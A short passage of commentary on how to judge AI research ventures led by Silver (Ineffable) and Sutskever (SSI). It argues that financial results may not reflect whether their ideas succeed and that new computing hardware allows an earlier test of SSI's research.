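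A company's financial results don't always show whether its founder was right about AI. If Google used Silver's ideas to build a better system than Ineffable's, Ineffable might fail even though the ideas had succeeded. If a larger company bought SSI for more than $32 billion, SSI's early investors would make a profit even if its research failed.

Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years runs until 2045, so a lack of results in the next few years could not prove him wrong. The new computers allow an earlier test, because Sutskever has said that SSI's research is ready for them and training runs at the leading companies take months. If SSI has nothing that outsiders can try two or three years after the computers arrive, its investors will have good reason to doubt that the research was worth scaling up.
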